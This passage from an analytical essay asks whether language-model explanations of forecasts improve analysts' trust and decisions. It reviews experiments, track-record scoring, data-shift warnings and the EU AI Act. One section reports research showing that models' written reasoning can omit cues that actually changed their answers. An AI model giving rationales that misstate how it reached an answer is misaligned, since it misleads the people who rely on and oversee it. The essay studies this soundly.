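
The attributions made a statistically significant difference only to the scores for experts, and that difference was small. A language model given no information about how the forecasting model had weighed its inputs wrote explanations that scored almost as well. An agency therefore can't conclude from high scores that an explanation describes how the forecasting model reached its forecast. This is true even of the accuracy score, because an explanation can state last week's consumption and the forecast correctly without explaining how one led to the other.

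The choice of language model mattered much more. Texts by DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.66, compared with 4.29 for GPT-4o and 3.90 for the much smaller Llama-3-8B. But DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two judges, and language models tend to favour their own writing. Averaging the two judges' scores reduces this bias but does not remove it.

The fourth forecasting model was a classical statistical one, the kind of readable model Rudin argues for, with coefficients that economists have interpreted for decades. Among explanations written without attributions, those of this model scored lowest, at 4.10, compared with 4.39 for gradient boosting. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that language models have seen fewer plain-language accounts of such coefficients, but they haven't tested this. An agency that uses a readable model may do better to show its staff the model itself than a language model's explanation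 of it.

### Five tests of usefulness

The team said explicitly that it had measured quality, not usefulness. Its follow-up, *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), tested whether texts like those that had scored well helped a reader do anything. The readers were again language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for people. Each model had also written half of the texts.

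The researchers trained a gradient-boosting model on 140 weeks of the household's electricity use and had it forecast each of the next 60 one week ahead. Its inputs were consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. The two language models each wrote an explanation of every forecast, in at most six bullet points and 200 words. The language models then made 2,730 judgements in five experiments, some with the written explanations and some without. In every comparison in the table, they saw the inputs, the forecast and the SHAP values, whether or not they had a written explanation.

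| Task | Correct without prose | Correct with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would respond to changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

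In the first experiment, the judges sorted each forecast's error into one of four sizes: under 5%, 5 to 15%, 15 to 30%, or 30% and above. Their accuracy fell from 41.7% without the prose to 39.2% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). In the placebo experiment, where the judges had the same task and the same kinds of information, accuracy rose slightly with the prose. Accuracy without the prose also differed by 3.3 points between the two experiments, more than the 2.5-point fall attributed to the prose in the first.

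The task was also a poor test of any explanation, because prose is unlikely to help much with a question that the judges could hardly answer from the numbers. The error was between 5% and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a judge who always chose that range would have been right 48.3% of the time. The judges did worse than this in both experiments, whatever information they had.

The third experiment used a task on which the prose was more likely to help. The researchers changed the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, for example by raising or lowering an earlier week's consumption by a quarter, and asked the judges whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. In the fourth, the judges studied five earlier forecasts and their outcomes, with or without prose, and then judged the next forecast without any. In both experiments they did about four to five points better with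 the prose, but neither gain was statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the prose didn't improve accuracy on any of the tasks. But the data are too sparse to rule out a modest benefit, and those from the fourth experiment are compatible with anything from a small loss to a large gain.

### An explanation of the wrong week

The placebo experiment also tested whether the content of the prose affected confidence. Both judges assessed each forecast with the text written for it and, separately, with a placebo text written for a different week.

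On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence was 3.81 without prose, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with the wrong one. The paper attributes these tiny increases to the presence of text rather than its content. This is plausible, because a judge who compared the wrong text with the figures should have noticed the mismatch and become less confident. But the increase from the wrong text narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the experiment was too small to show that the two texts had equal effects.

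In the first experiment, the judges' average confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.81 when they received the SHAP values and the model's accuracy statistics. It rose to 3.92 when they also received the prose, but this further increase was not significant. Their accuracy barely changed, so the numbers may have reassured them at least as much as the prose did.

### When the inputs are wrong

The fifth experiment gave the clearest result. The researchers corrupted the record of previous weeks so that consumption looked too low in the cold months and too high in the warm ones. They reran the forecasting model, recalculated the SHAP values and had the language models write new explanations. The judges had to say whether each forecast was reliable. They caught 30% of the forecasts based on corrupted inputs when they had no written explanations, and 15% when they had them.

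The explanations described the SHAP values faithfully, and the SHAP values were computed from the forecasting model in the usual way. A conflict forecast could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a data feed from Sudan breaks down and reports hardly any deaths. The model forecasts a quiet month, SHAP correctly attributes the forecast mostly to the low recent death toll, and the language model writes that the risk has fallen because the fighting has eased. A desk officer who saw only the odd death toll might have phoned someone to check it, but she is less likely to do so after reading a plausible explanation for it.

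Lukassen and colleagues interpret the result as a loss of the ability to spot unreliable forecasts. The raw counts suggest a slightly different interpretation, that the prose made judges more trusting in general without making them worse at telling forecasts from corrupted inputs apart from normal ones. Without prose, the judges called a forecast unreliable in 36 of 120 judgements on corrupted inputs and 6 of 120 on normal ones. With prose, they did so in 36 of 240 and 4 of 240. The share called unreliable therefore fell by half for corrupted inputs and by two thirds for normal ones. This interpretation is tentative because the counts for normal forecasts are very small.

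Either way, the judges missed more bad forecasts, which is what matters to an agency. But the remedy may depend on why they missed them. If readers of a narrative explanation become generally less suspicious, a clearer or more detailed text won't necessarily help. They need something outside the text that prompts them to check the forecast, such as a separate warning that the inputs are unusual.

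It is unclear how far these results apply to people. Language models don't get tired or worry about a minister's reaction, and Lukassen and colleagues note that the models are weak at checking numbers, which these tasks required. The researchers suspect that people would be misled even more, because fluent writing sways them more easily, but the experiments can't show this. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. A newer model's explanation might mention the strange consumption figures, but it might also be more persuasive.

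### What people say about the prose

*Can AI Help Explain AI* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested explanations by a more recent language model on human readers. In August 2026 the researchers recruited 128 people through an online platform and showed them charts explaining seven models, which predicted outcomes such as credit risk, bicycle rentals and faulty circuit boards. Each participant saw all seven charts twice, once alone and once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the two orders began with the explanations, so that the researchers could account for any improvement from practice.

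After each chart, participants rated on a five-point scale how well they understood the model and how much they trusted its prediction. With the prose, average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Understanding rose significantly for all seven charts, and trust for six. People who had rarely used explanation tools gained the most. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention checks, but their results were similar.

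In an earlier version of the experiment, with 63 different participants and explanations written by GPT-4o, understanding rose by 0.43 and trust by 0.30. The gains were no larger with the newer model, though differences between the two groups may have hidden an improvement.

Participants who felt they understood a model better with the prose also tended to trust it more, and this accounted for almost all of the increase in trust. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the prose may have helped people understand the charts, or may have given them an illusion of understanding. The study can't show which happened, because the researchers didn't test whether participants could answer a question about a chart or notice a mistaken prediction. Participants had much more to read on the pages with prose but spent only about 5% longer on them, a difference that could be due to chance.

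The researchers also instructed the language model to end each text by saying how the chart helps real users, and to include any relevant gains in accuracy. In the text beside the circuit-board chart, participants read that such charts had helped inspectors raise their detection of defects from 82% to 93%. The page that showed the chart alone did not include these figures. Part of the increase in trust may therefore be a reasonable response to the reported improvement, and an agency couldn't expect the same increase from text that only describes the attributions.

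Under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, the increase in trust would be warranted only if it depended on how trustworthy the models were. Truss and colleagues didn't compare good models with bad ones, so we can't tell from their results whether it did. They recommend that organisations also measure comprehension, error detection and reliance before using such texts for important decisions.

Another 2026 experiment did measure decisions. According to the abstract reproduced by Science to Startup, a site that summarises research papers, narrative explanations written by language models did not meaningfully change people's accuracy compared with the AI's prediction alone. People who saw a narrative relied on the AI more, whether its prediction was right or wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive narratives may have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong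 ones. Bansal and colleagues found something similar in 2021 with older kinds of explanation.

### When the language model makes the judgement itself

In the pipeline, the language model only describes a forecast that another model has made, and an analyst can check its paragraph against the SHAP values. An agency could instead give a language model the news reports and statistics and ask it for both a forecast and the reasons for it. These reasons are called a rationale, and the analyst has no attributions to check them against.

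Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested how people respond to such rationales. They had 228 people screen 48 entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, producing 3,002 decisions. A language model had already recommended that each entry pass or fail. Some evaluators saw no recommendation, some saw only the recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The participants were 72 experts and 156 non-expert screeners from the community, according to a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, although press reports describe them as experienced evaluators.

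People followed recommendations more often when the recommendations came with a rationale, but their decisions were no better than those of people who saw only the recommendation. Lane and colleagues found that people were swayed by how persuasive a rationale was and how consistent its assessment of an entry was across the criteria, neither of which shows that a recommendation is right.

The most worrying effect was that rationales made people especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject, according to a later version of the paper described by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. Some of those recommendations were wrong, and evaluators with rationales rejected substantially more entries that an expert panel thought should go through. The 2025 abstract reports that both groups with AI help did better than people working alone, but in the later version only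 recommendations without rationales improved decisions.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company's summary of the study, reports that decisions matched the AI's recommendations about 75% of the time in both groups that saw them, compared with 54% among people working alone. If these secondhand figures are right, people deferred mostly to the recommendation, and the rationale mainly affected which recommendations they followed. The study also counts a rejection as wrong only in the sense that the evaluator disagreed with a few experts, and nobody yet knows which entries would have succeeded.

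Screening competition entries is much like drawing up a conflict watch list. Both involve choosing a few cases from many with limited information, and rejected cases are not reviewed again. If a language model explained convincingly why a country would stay quiet, an analyst might leave that country off the list and learn of the mistake only when fighting began. Wrongly adding a country would waste some of her time, but she could correct the mistake within weeks. However, an analyst follows the same countries month after month, so she may be harder to persuade than someone reading a competition entry for the first time.

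### Whether a rationale gives the real reasons

People would have better grounds for following a rationale if it reported what had produced the answer. Language models generate text in order, so a rationale written after a forecast can't have influenced that forecast. Many recent models write long reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can influence the answer, but it may still be an incomplete or inaccurate account of how the model reached it.

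Levy and colleagues review the evidence on whether the reasoning a language model writes is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. In some experiments, researchers planted a cue in the question, such as a hint from the user or a pattern in the position of the right answers. The cue changed the model's answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention it. In others, researchers altered the reasoning partway through, and the final answer often stayed the same. The review also cites work from 2025 and 2026 showing that more capable models don't necessarily write more faithful reasoning.

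A ministry official could give a language model the equivalent of a planted hint. Suppose she asks it to forecast inflation and mentions that her department expects 2%. The model might move its forecast towards 2% and then explain the figure entirely in terms of wages and energy prices. The official would take this as independent support for the department's view, although she had given the model that figure.

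Analysts can't easily solve this problem with the methods used for ordinary forecasting models. Integrated gradients, for example, requires the output to change smoothly with the input. A reasoning model's output doesn't, because the model picks one word after another, partly at random. Other attribution methods can explain the choice of a single word, but not pages of reasoning.

Levy and colleagues instead measure how much part of a question influences the model's answer by deleting that part. They run the model ten times on the full question and ten times on the shortened one, then compare how often it gives the original answer. They use only questions on which the model gave the same answer in at least 70% of its original runs, so that ordinary randomness isn't mistaken for the effect of a deletion.

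An analyst could test a forecast in a similar way. Suppose a language model forecasts in nine runs out of ten that deaths in Sudan will exceed 1,000 next month, and its rationale focuses on the collapse of a ceasefire. She removes the ceasefire report from the briefing and runs the model ten more times. If it still gives the same answer nine times, the report probably had little influence, despite its prominence in the rationale. If it gives that answer only three times, the report mattered. However, another document may contain the same news, in which case removing one report will change little, just as dropping one of two identical price series would.

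Because all these runs take a lot of computation, Levy and colleagues trained a separate program to predict the results from a single piece of reasoning. Its predictions were more accurate than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two much larger language models that read the same reasoning as ordinary text. The reasoning evidently contains information about what influenced the answer, but a reader can't reliably find it by following the argument. These tests used small models on mathematics, factual claims and logic puzzles. Forecasts of wars or inflation depend on more uncertain evidence, so the results are a reason to be cautious about the rationales given for such forecasts, but they don't measure how often those rationales mislead.

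### Judging a language model by its record

If the rationale may be unreliable, an analyst could rely on the system's past accuracy instead. Past accuracy is harder to establish for a language model than for the models in earlier sections. The VIEWS team could test its models on years left out of their training data. Last year's internet probably contains accounts of what happened in those years, so asking a language model trained on it to "forecast" them tests recall as well as forecasting ability. The Canadian payments model's charts of the 2020 slump had the same problem on a smaller scale.

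A fair test of a language model's forecasts uses only events that happened after its training data end, and keeps news published after the forecast date out of any searches the model makes. By the time an agency can check a three-year forecast, the developer will almost certainly have replaced the model, and the old version's good record is weaker evidence about the new one. Testing short-range forecasts for many countries avoids most of this delay, although the outcomes are not fully independent because wars can spread across borders.

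## Ways to make trust follow forecast accuracy

An analyst deciding how far to trust a forecast can use better evidence than an explanation. She can check how earlier forecasts turned out, look for signs that this month's data are unusual, or compare the model's figure with an estimate she wrote down before seeing it. These checks take time, and some may make her more suspicious of all forecasts, including accurate ones.

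Too much suspicion is expensive when the model is good. In the earlier example of 100 districts, 80 forecasts were right and 20 were wrong. If the analyst becomes one percentage point less likely to accept wrong forecasts, she makes 0.2 more correct calls on average. If she becomes one point less likely to accept right ones, she makes 0.8 fewer. In general, when a share *a* of forecasts are right, a remedy improves her decisions only if

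$$(1-a)\,d_w>a\,d_r$$

Here *d_w* is the fall in her acceptance of wrong forecasts and *d_r* is the fall in her acceptance of right ones. With a model that is right 80% of the time, *d_w* has to be more than four times *d_r*. An agency therefore can't tell whether this condition is met from an experiment that reports only *d_w*, the fall in over-reliance.

### Scoring past forecasts

An agency builds a track record by saving every forecast on the day it comes out and later comparing it with the outcome. Running today's model on old data doesn't give the same record, because the model may have learned from those outcomes. DHIS2's *Temporary model explainability and plots*, a guide for people who build disease forecasts on its software, presents explanations as important for building trust and supplies code for charts of a model's coefficients and errors. But the code calculates the errors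 on the data used to train the model, so they will usually be smaller than the errors of real forecasts.

Suppose a model forecasts monthly conflict deaths in one region, and the agency has saved 50 months of forecasts. They missed the outcome by 18 deaths on average, which is the model's mean absolute error. A naive forecast that each month would equal the month before missed by 20. The model's errors were therefore 10% smaller:

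$$1-\frac{18}{20}=0.10$$

The model also gave a 90% interval each month, a range meant to contain the outcome nine times in ten. The intervals contained 35 of the 50 outcomes, when they should have contained about 45.

The analyst now knows that the model is little better than a forecast she could make herself in a few seconds. Even the 10% improvement may be due to chance. If the monthly gap between the two errors had a standard deviation of 15 deaths, the average gap of 2 would have a standard error of about 2.1, so the model might be no better than the naive forecast.

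She also knows that the intervals are much too narrow. If each had a 90% chance of containing the outcome, and the months were independent, the chance of 35 or fewer successes in 50 would be less than 1 in 10,000. Misses tend to come in runs, so the true chance is higher, but she still shouldn't tell a minister that the top of the range is close to the worst case. She couldn't have learned any of this from an attribution chart, because the bars divide up the forecast without using the outcome and would look the same if all 50 intervals had contained it.

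The record can also be used to correct the intervals. Suppose the intervals extended 22 deaths either side of the forecast, but 45 of the 50 outcomes fell within 41 deaths of it. Extending the intervals to 41 either side would have given the advertised 90% coverage. A fixed correction like this can fail when conditions change. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested sets of likely answers that combine human and AI judgement. When the data became noisier or the people changed how they judged, a fixed method's coverage drifted from its target and didn't recover, while a method that updated as results came in stayed close. A simple updating method for the conflict model would widen the interval by nine deaths on each side after every miss and narrow it by one after every success, so the changes cancel out when one month in ten is a miss. However, this widens the intervals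 only after they have failed, and a very wide interval may be of little use.

People seem to respond to accuracy they have seen for themselves. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled studies in which observed accuracy often affected trust and reliance more than the accuracy or confidence figures people were given. This suggests showing analysts a list of past forecasts and outcomes as well as a summary score, although reading about misses is different from experiencing them. Analysts may also overreact to the misses. Ventura and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, *Algorithm aversion*, on people who wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them err. An analyst who sees that the model missed the start of a war might give up on it, even if the naive forecast missed by more. Printing both errors side by side should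 make that less likely.

The main difficulty, as with language models, is that an agency may replace a model before there are enough outcomes to judge its accuracy. Pooling forecasts from many countries helps, but a good average record doesn't show that the model is accurate for Sudan.

### Warnings about unusual data

A model's track record reflects the conditions under which it made its past forecasts. It can be a poor guide after distribution shift, a change that makes new inputs unlike the training data. Some models decline to answer when they are unsure, but this protection tends to fail under such a shift. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested such models on increasingly distorted images and on cancer slides from a different hospital system. As the shift grew, the models became confidently wrong, so the cases they still answered were no longer just the easy ones. The paper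 recommends a separate check for shift.

An input check compares new inputs with the training data and raises a warning if they are far from anything in it. The agency should show this warning separately from the explanation, because the language models that judged electricity forecasts caught fewer of the forecasts based on corrupted inputs when given written explanations.

The obvious drawback is false alarms. Suppose the check covers 191 countries and flags 1% of normal months. It will then raise about two false alarms a month. If a data feed breaks in one country every four months and the check catches 80% of these faults, only about one warning in ten will be about a real fault. Some of the other warnings may still be useful, since a new war also produces unusual data. But an analyst who has investigated a dozen false alarms may stop reading the warnings.

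Checks on the inputs also miss changes in how the inputs relate to the outcome. If a government starts subsidising bread, high grain prices may no longer lead to hunger, although the price data look normal. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examined this kind of change in systems that answer only when they are likely to be right. Comparing old and new inputs gave no usable signal for correcting the systems. Data on new outcomes helped, but after a change of 5% the corrected system had to stop answering about half of the cases it had answered before, and after a change of 10% it stopped answering altogether. Monitoring detected only 11.3% of a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks, and one monthly series would take more than 160 years to supply that many outcomes.

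These software tests establish when a warning could be right, but not whether analysts would act on it or start rejecting good forecasts. In the experiment by Ventura and colleagues, every participant saw a score for how closely each case resembled the model's training data, so nobody can tell what difference the score made.

### Telling people about a model's limits

Ventura and colleagues varied the introduction to the model. They recruited 418 people meant to represent the UK population and showed each of them 15 images of skin lesions. Every image came with a model's score for the likelihood of melanoma, the score for similarity to the training data, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction. Participants rated each prediction from 0 to 100 for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. The 10% of participants who best estimated the model's accuracy earned a bonus.

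One group saw no example predictions beforehand. Other groups saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The limitation group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same.

Learning about this weakness didn't make people more wary. Trust in individual predictions averaged about 73 in the limitation group and 67 in the group without examples. Admitting the weakness may have made the developers seem more honest, or the extra material may have looked thorough. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same two kinds of example without the warning. Trust was only about two points lower in that group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42), so it is uncertain whether the warning itself had any effect.

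The researchers also measured calibration, or how close people's ratings came to the model's actual performance. They compared the ratings with six benchmarks of performance, such as the share of correct predictions among the 15 each participant saw. The limitation group differed significantly from the group without examples on three benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy. A general questionnaire about trust in the system showed no reliable difference once the researchers adjusted for how trusting people were to begin with.

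Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular predictions people saw mattered more than the introduction. On average, the set of 15 images accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and the benchmark, while the introduction added about 3%. Much of that 31% may arise because the model was more accurate on some sets than on others. Even if everybody had answered 70 to every question, the gap would have been larger for some sets. The sets accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

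Calibration didn't improve over the 15 images either, but participants never learned which predictions were correct, so the experiment is a weak test of whether seeing a model's track record could improve it. The experiment also measured ratings rather than decisions, so it doesn't show whether disclosure reduces over-reliance or leads people to reject good advice. An agency should still disclose a model's known weaknesses, because analysts may need them to interpret a particular forecast, but it can't assume that disclosure will make anyone more careful.

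### Forecasting before seeing the model

An analyst can also write down her own estimate before she opens the model's forecast. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people and found that they significantly reduced over-reliance compared with two ordinary kinds of explanation. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than people who don't, so the analysts most likely to accept a forecast without thinking may benefit least.

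Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who got less enjoyment from thinking. Committing to an answer first isn't enough by itself either, since people in the car-price experiment did so and still gave up some right answers.

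Decisions can get better or worse when over-reliance falls, as in two invented outcomes for the 100-district example. In both, making her own forecast before seeing the model's lowers the analyst's acceptance of wrong forecasts from 80% to 50%. Her decisions improve in the first outcome because she becomes more discerning, but they get worse in the second because she mostly becomes attached to her own estimate.

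| | Right forecasts accepted (of 80) | Wrong forecasts accepted (of 20) | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations only | 72 | 16 | 76 |
| Forecasting first, more discerning | 68 | 10 | 78 |
| Forecasting first, more stubborn | 60 | 10 | 70 |

Writing down estimates also gives the agency a track record for the analyst, which is useful even if it changes nobody's mind. After a few years of forecasts for many countries, the agency can see whether moving towards the model's figure made her estimates better or worse. It could also combine her forecasts with the model's by formula. If she forecasts 30 deaths, the model forecasts 50, and past results justify weights of 0.4 for her forecast and 0.6 for the model's, the combined forecast is 42.

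Weights fitted to one subject may not suit another. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) fitted weights for human and model forecasts on all topics but one, then tested them on the topic left out. Some topics showed little or no loss of accuracy, and on questions about closing prices these weights did better than weights fitted to that topic alone. But the relationship between people's forecasts and the model's could change from topic to topic in ways that were hard to anticipate. An agency should therefore be wary of using weights fitted to conflict forecasts to combine forecasts of food prices.

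The procedure works only if analysts haven't seen the model's figure, which is hard to ensure when forecasts are public or colleagues discuss them. It also takes more time than the other remedies here, so an agency might use it only for the most important forecasts.

### Arguing against the forecast

An agency could give the analyst reasons to doubt a forecast as well as reasons to believe it. For example, next to a forecast of 4,300 deaths, it could list past months when the data looked similar but the violence soon eased. These cases should make the analyst less inclined to treat a plausible story as the only one.

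However, people can argue against any forecast. If the arguments against right forecasts are usually as persuasive as those against wrong ones, the analyst will accept fewer of both. For example, if her acceptance rate falls by ten percentage points for each, then with 80 right forecasts and 20 wrong ones, she rejects eight more right forecasts and two more wrong ones. For her trust to follow accuracy, the arguments have to be more persuasive when the forecast is wrong. This is more likely if they come from actual past cases than from a language model told to argue against the forecast.

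A related technique did well in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of people writing with AI help. Before accepting the AI's plan, some participants answered prompts about its assumptions, and others worked through what-if questions. The prompts about assumptions reduced over-reliance without making the task feel more demanding, and people's trust better matched the quality of the AI's output. This better match is more encouraging than a fall in over-reliance alone, because the paper also addresses people's rejection of good output. But the prompts made writers look for weaknesses themselves, whereas an opposing explanation would give them the weaknesses. The assumptions in a writing plan are also far easier to examine than those in a model of inflation.

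This kind of prompt could be a single question to the analyst, such as what would have to be true for deaths to fall instead. She could answer in a few minutes, and the agency could later check whether her answers had identified the forecasts that failed.

### How an agency could test its own explanations

None of these experiments tested economists or conflict analysts on their own forecasts, so an agency that wants to know whether its explanations help will have to run its own test. It could randomise which live forecasts come with explanations, as described earlier, but it would take a long time to collect enough wrong forecasts. Testing analysts on old forecasts, whose outcomes the agency already knows, is quicker.

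Each analyst would see some forecasts alone, some with the real explanation, and some with a placebo, in random order. The placebo would be an explanation computed for another country's forecast. That country should have a similar forecast and similar recent history, because analysts would spot an obvious mismatch and the test would show only that they were paying attention. As in the experiment proposed earlier, everyone should also see the model's track record. The agency could add other versions, such as interval counterfactuals or the forecast of an interpretable model.

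The exercise needs known errors of two kinds, past forecasts that turned out wrong and forecasts made by rerunning the model on deliberately damaged data, for example with a month of deaths missing. These test different things, because analysts can see the damage in the data but may not be able to see the cause of an ordinary miss there. Analysts should know that the exercise contains planted errors, and nobody should plant them in forecasts that others might act on.

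The main difficulty is the number of cases required. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45% in the acceptance of wrong forecasts, the agency would need about 170 decisions on wrong forecasts for each version, or 510 for three, by the usual sample-size formula. With 20 analysts, each would have to judge about 26 wrong forecasts. If one forecast in five is wrong, as in real use, each analyst would have to judge 130 forecasts in total, which would take nearly 11 hours at five minutes per forecast. The agency could save time by making half of the forecasts wrong, but the fraud study described earlier used a similarly unrealistic mix, and its favourable result did not hold under real conditions.

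The agency would then count how often analysts accepted correct forecasts and how often they accepted wrong ones, and measure how close their final estimates came to the outcomes. If real explanations helped analysts find damaged data but not ordinary forecast errors, the agency could keep them for checking data and stop presenting them as a reason for confidence. Another version of the test could use forecasts from a deliberately weaker model. If analysts' trust is warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, it should fall when they see these forecasts.

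Satisfaction is worth recording, because staff won't keep using a display they hate, but it can't replace the other scores. In the writing experiment, people said the what-if questions were more helpful for giving the AI feedback, but the prompts about assumptions more consistently improved how they used its output. An agency that chose between the two designs by survey might have picked the less effective one.

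### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act is the bloc's best-known legal duty to explain AI-assisted decisions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current text. A person can ask for an explanation if an organisation used the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about her, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

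In July 2026 the EU published amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, that postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the rules for classifying high-risk systems in areas such as employment, migration and essential services, and the duties of organisations that supply or use them, start on 2 December 2027. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, so the right to an explanation formally applies already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems in these areas are high-risk do not yet apply, so it is unclear what anyone could successfully demand before December 2027. Systems in use before the new rules begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities that use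 high-risk systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A jobseeker who is refused a training place because a model rated her as low risk might be able to use Article 86, if the profiling system counts as controlling access to essential public services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of what should and shouldn't count, but they are not yet final.

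Article 86 hardly applies to policy analysts' work. A forecast of inflation or battle deaths is not a decision about a particular person, and neither clearly falls within the areas on the high-risk list. Lawmakers have considered a broader list. A European Parliament text classed tools for forecasting people's movements at borders as high-risk, which PICUM, a migrants' rights network, welcomed in its statement *AI Act*. Even then, a person could ask for an explanation under Article 86 only if she were the subject of a decision, for example if a ministry used a regional forecast to decide which applicants qualified for help. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover some conflict forecasts.

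One duty does apply to ordinary forecasting models. Article 4, which concerns how well staff understand AI, covers anyone who supplies or uses an AI system in their work, whatever its risk. It originally required organisations to do their best to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. Since the AI Omnibus, they need only take measures to help staff develop that understanding, and they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

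Neither article requires an organisation to show that its explanations improve decisions. An agency could comply with Article 86 by giving a clear explanation that the jobseeker understood, even if it had never helped a counsellor catch a mistake. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because the article is meant to help people who want to understand or contest a decision, whose needs differ from an analyst's.

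### Explanations as accountability

Members of the public seem to value explanations from the state. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two experiments on representative samples, using a mock version of a system that the Dutch police run. The real system assesses reports of online trade fraud, such as fake web shops, according to Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*. In the first experiment, 717 people saw an explanation of the procedure, the reasons for the recommendation, both or neither. Any explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested explanations that told people specifically what to do to get the outcome they wanted. The paper concludes that explanations of any form increase trust, and suggests that people may be responding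 to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

By contrast, Selten and colleagues found no clear effect of explanations on trust among the Dutch police officers described earlier. Officers can compare the advice with their own experience, while a citizen reporting a fake web shop may have no other basis for judging it.

If people trust a system more because someone took the trouble to explain it, their trust could rise just as much when the system is bad. That extra trust in the system is unwarranted. It could still be reasonable to trust the police more, provided that forces willing to explain themselves are also more willing to correct mistakes. But once every agency knows that any explanation raises trust, even the least trustworthy will supply one, and offering an explanation will no longer distinguish good agencies from bad ones.

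One argument for explanations doesn't depend on trust or accuracy. A government that uses its power over people owes them reasons, partly so that they can object. If a ministry cuts a region's budget because of a forecast, members of parliament should be able to find out what data the model used, who chose the data and whether any official questioned the result. They may discover that the model relied on something the ministry had promised not to use. That would be worth knowing even if the forecast was accurate and the explanation didn't improve any analyst's decisions.

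This argument does not excuse an agency's misleading chart. An explanation that names the wrong inputs leads critics to blame the wrong thing and protects whoever made the mistake, so explanations for accountability need to be at least as faithful as explanations for analysts. Interpretable models have an advantage here. For complex models, Coyle argues in the Brookings article that accountability will almost always mean monitoring and evaluating results afterwards, and notes that governments do surprisingly little of this. If the agency published the saved forecasts and outcomes that analysts need, they would supply much of the evidence for that evaluation.
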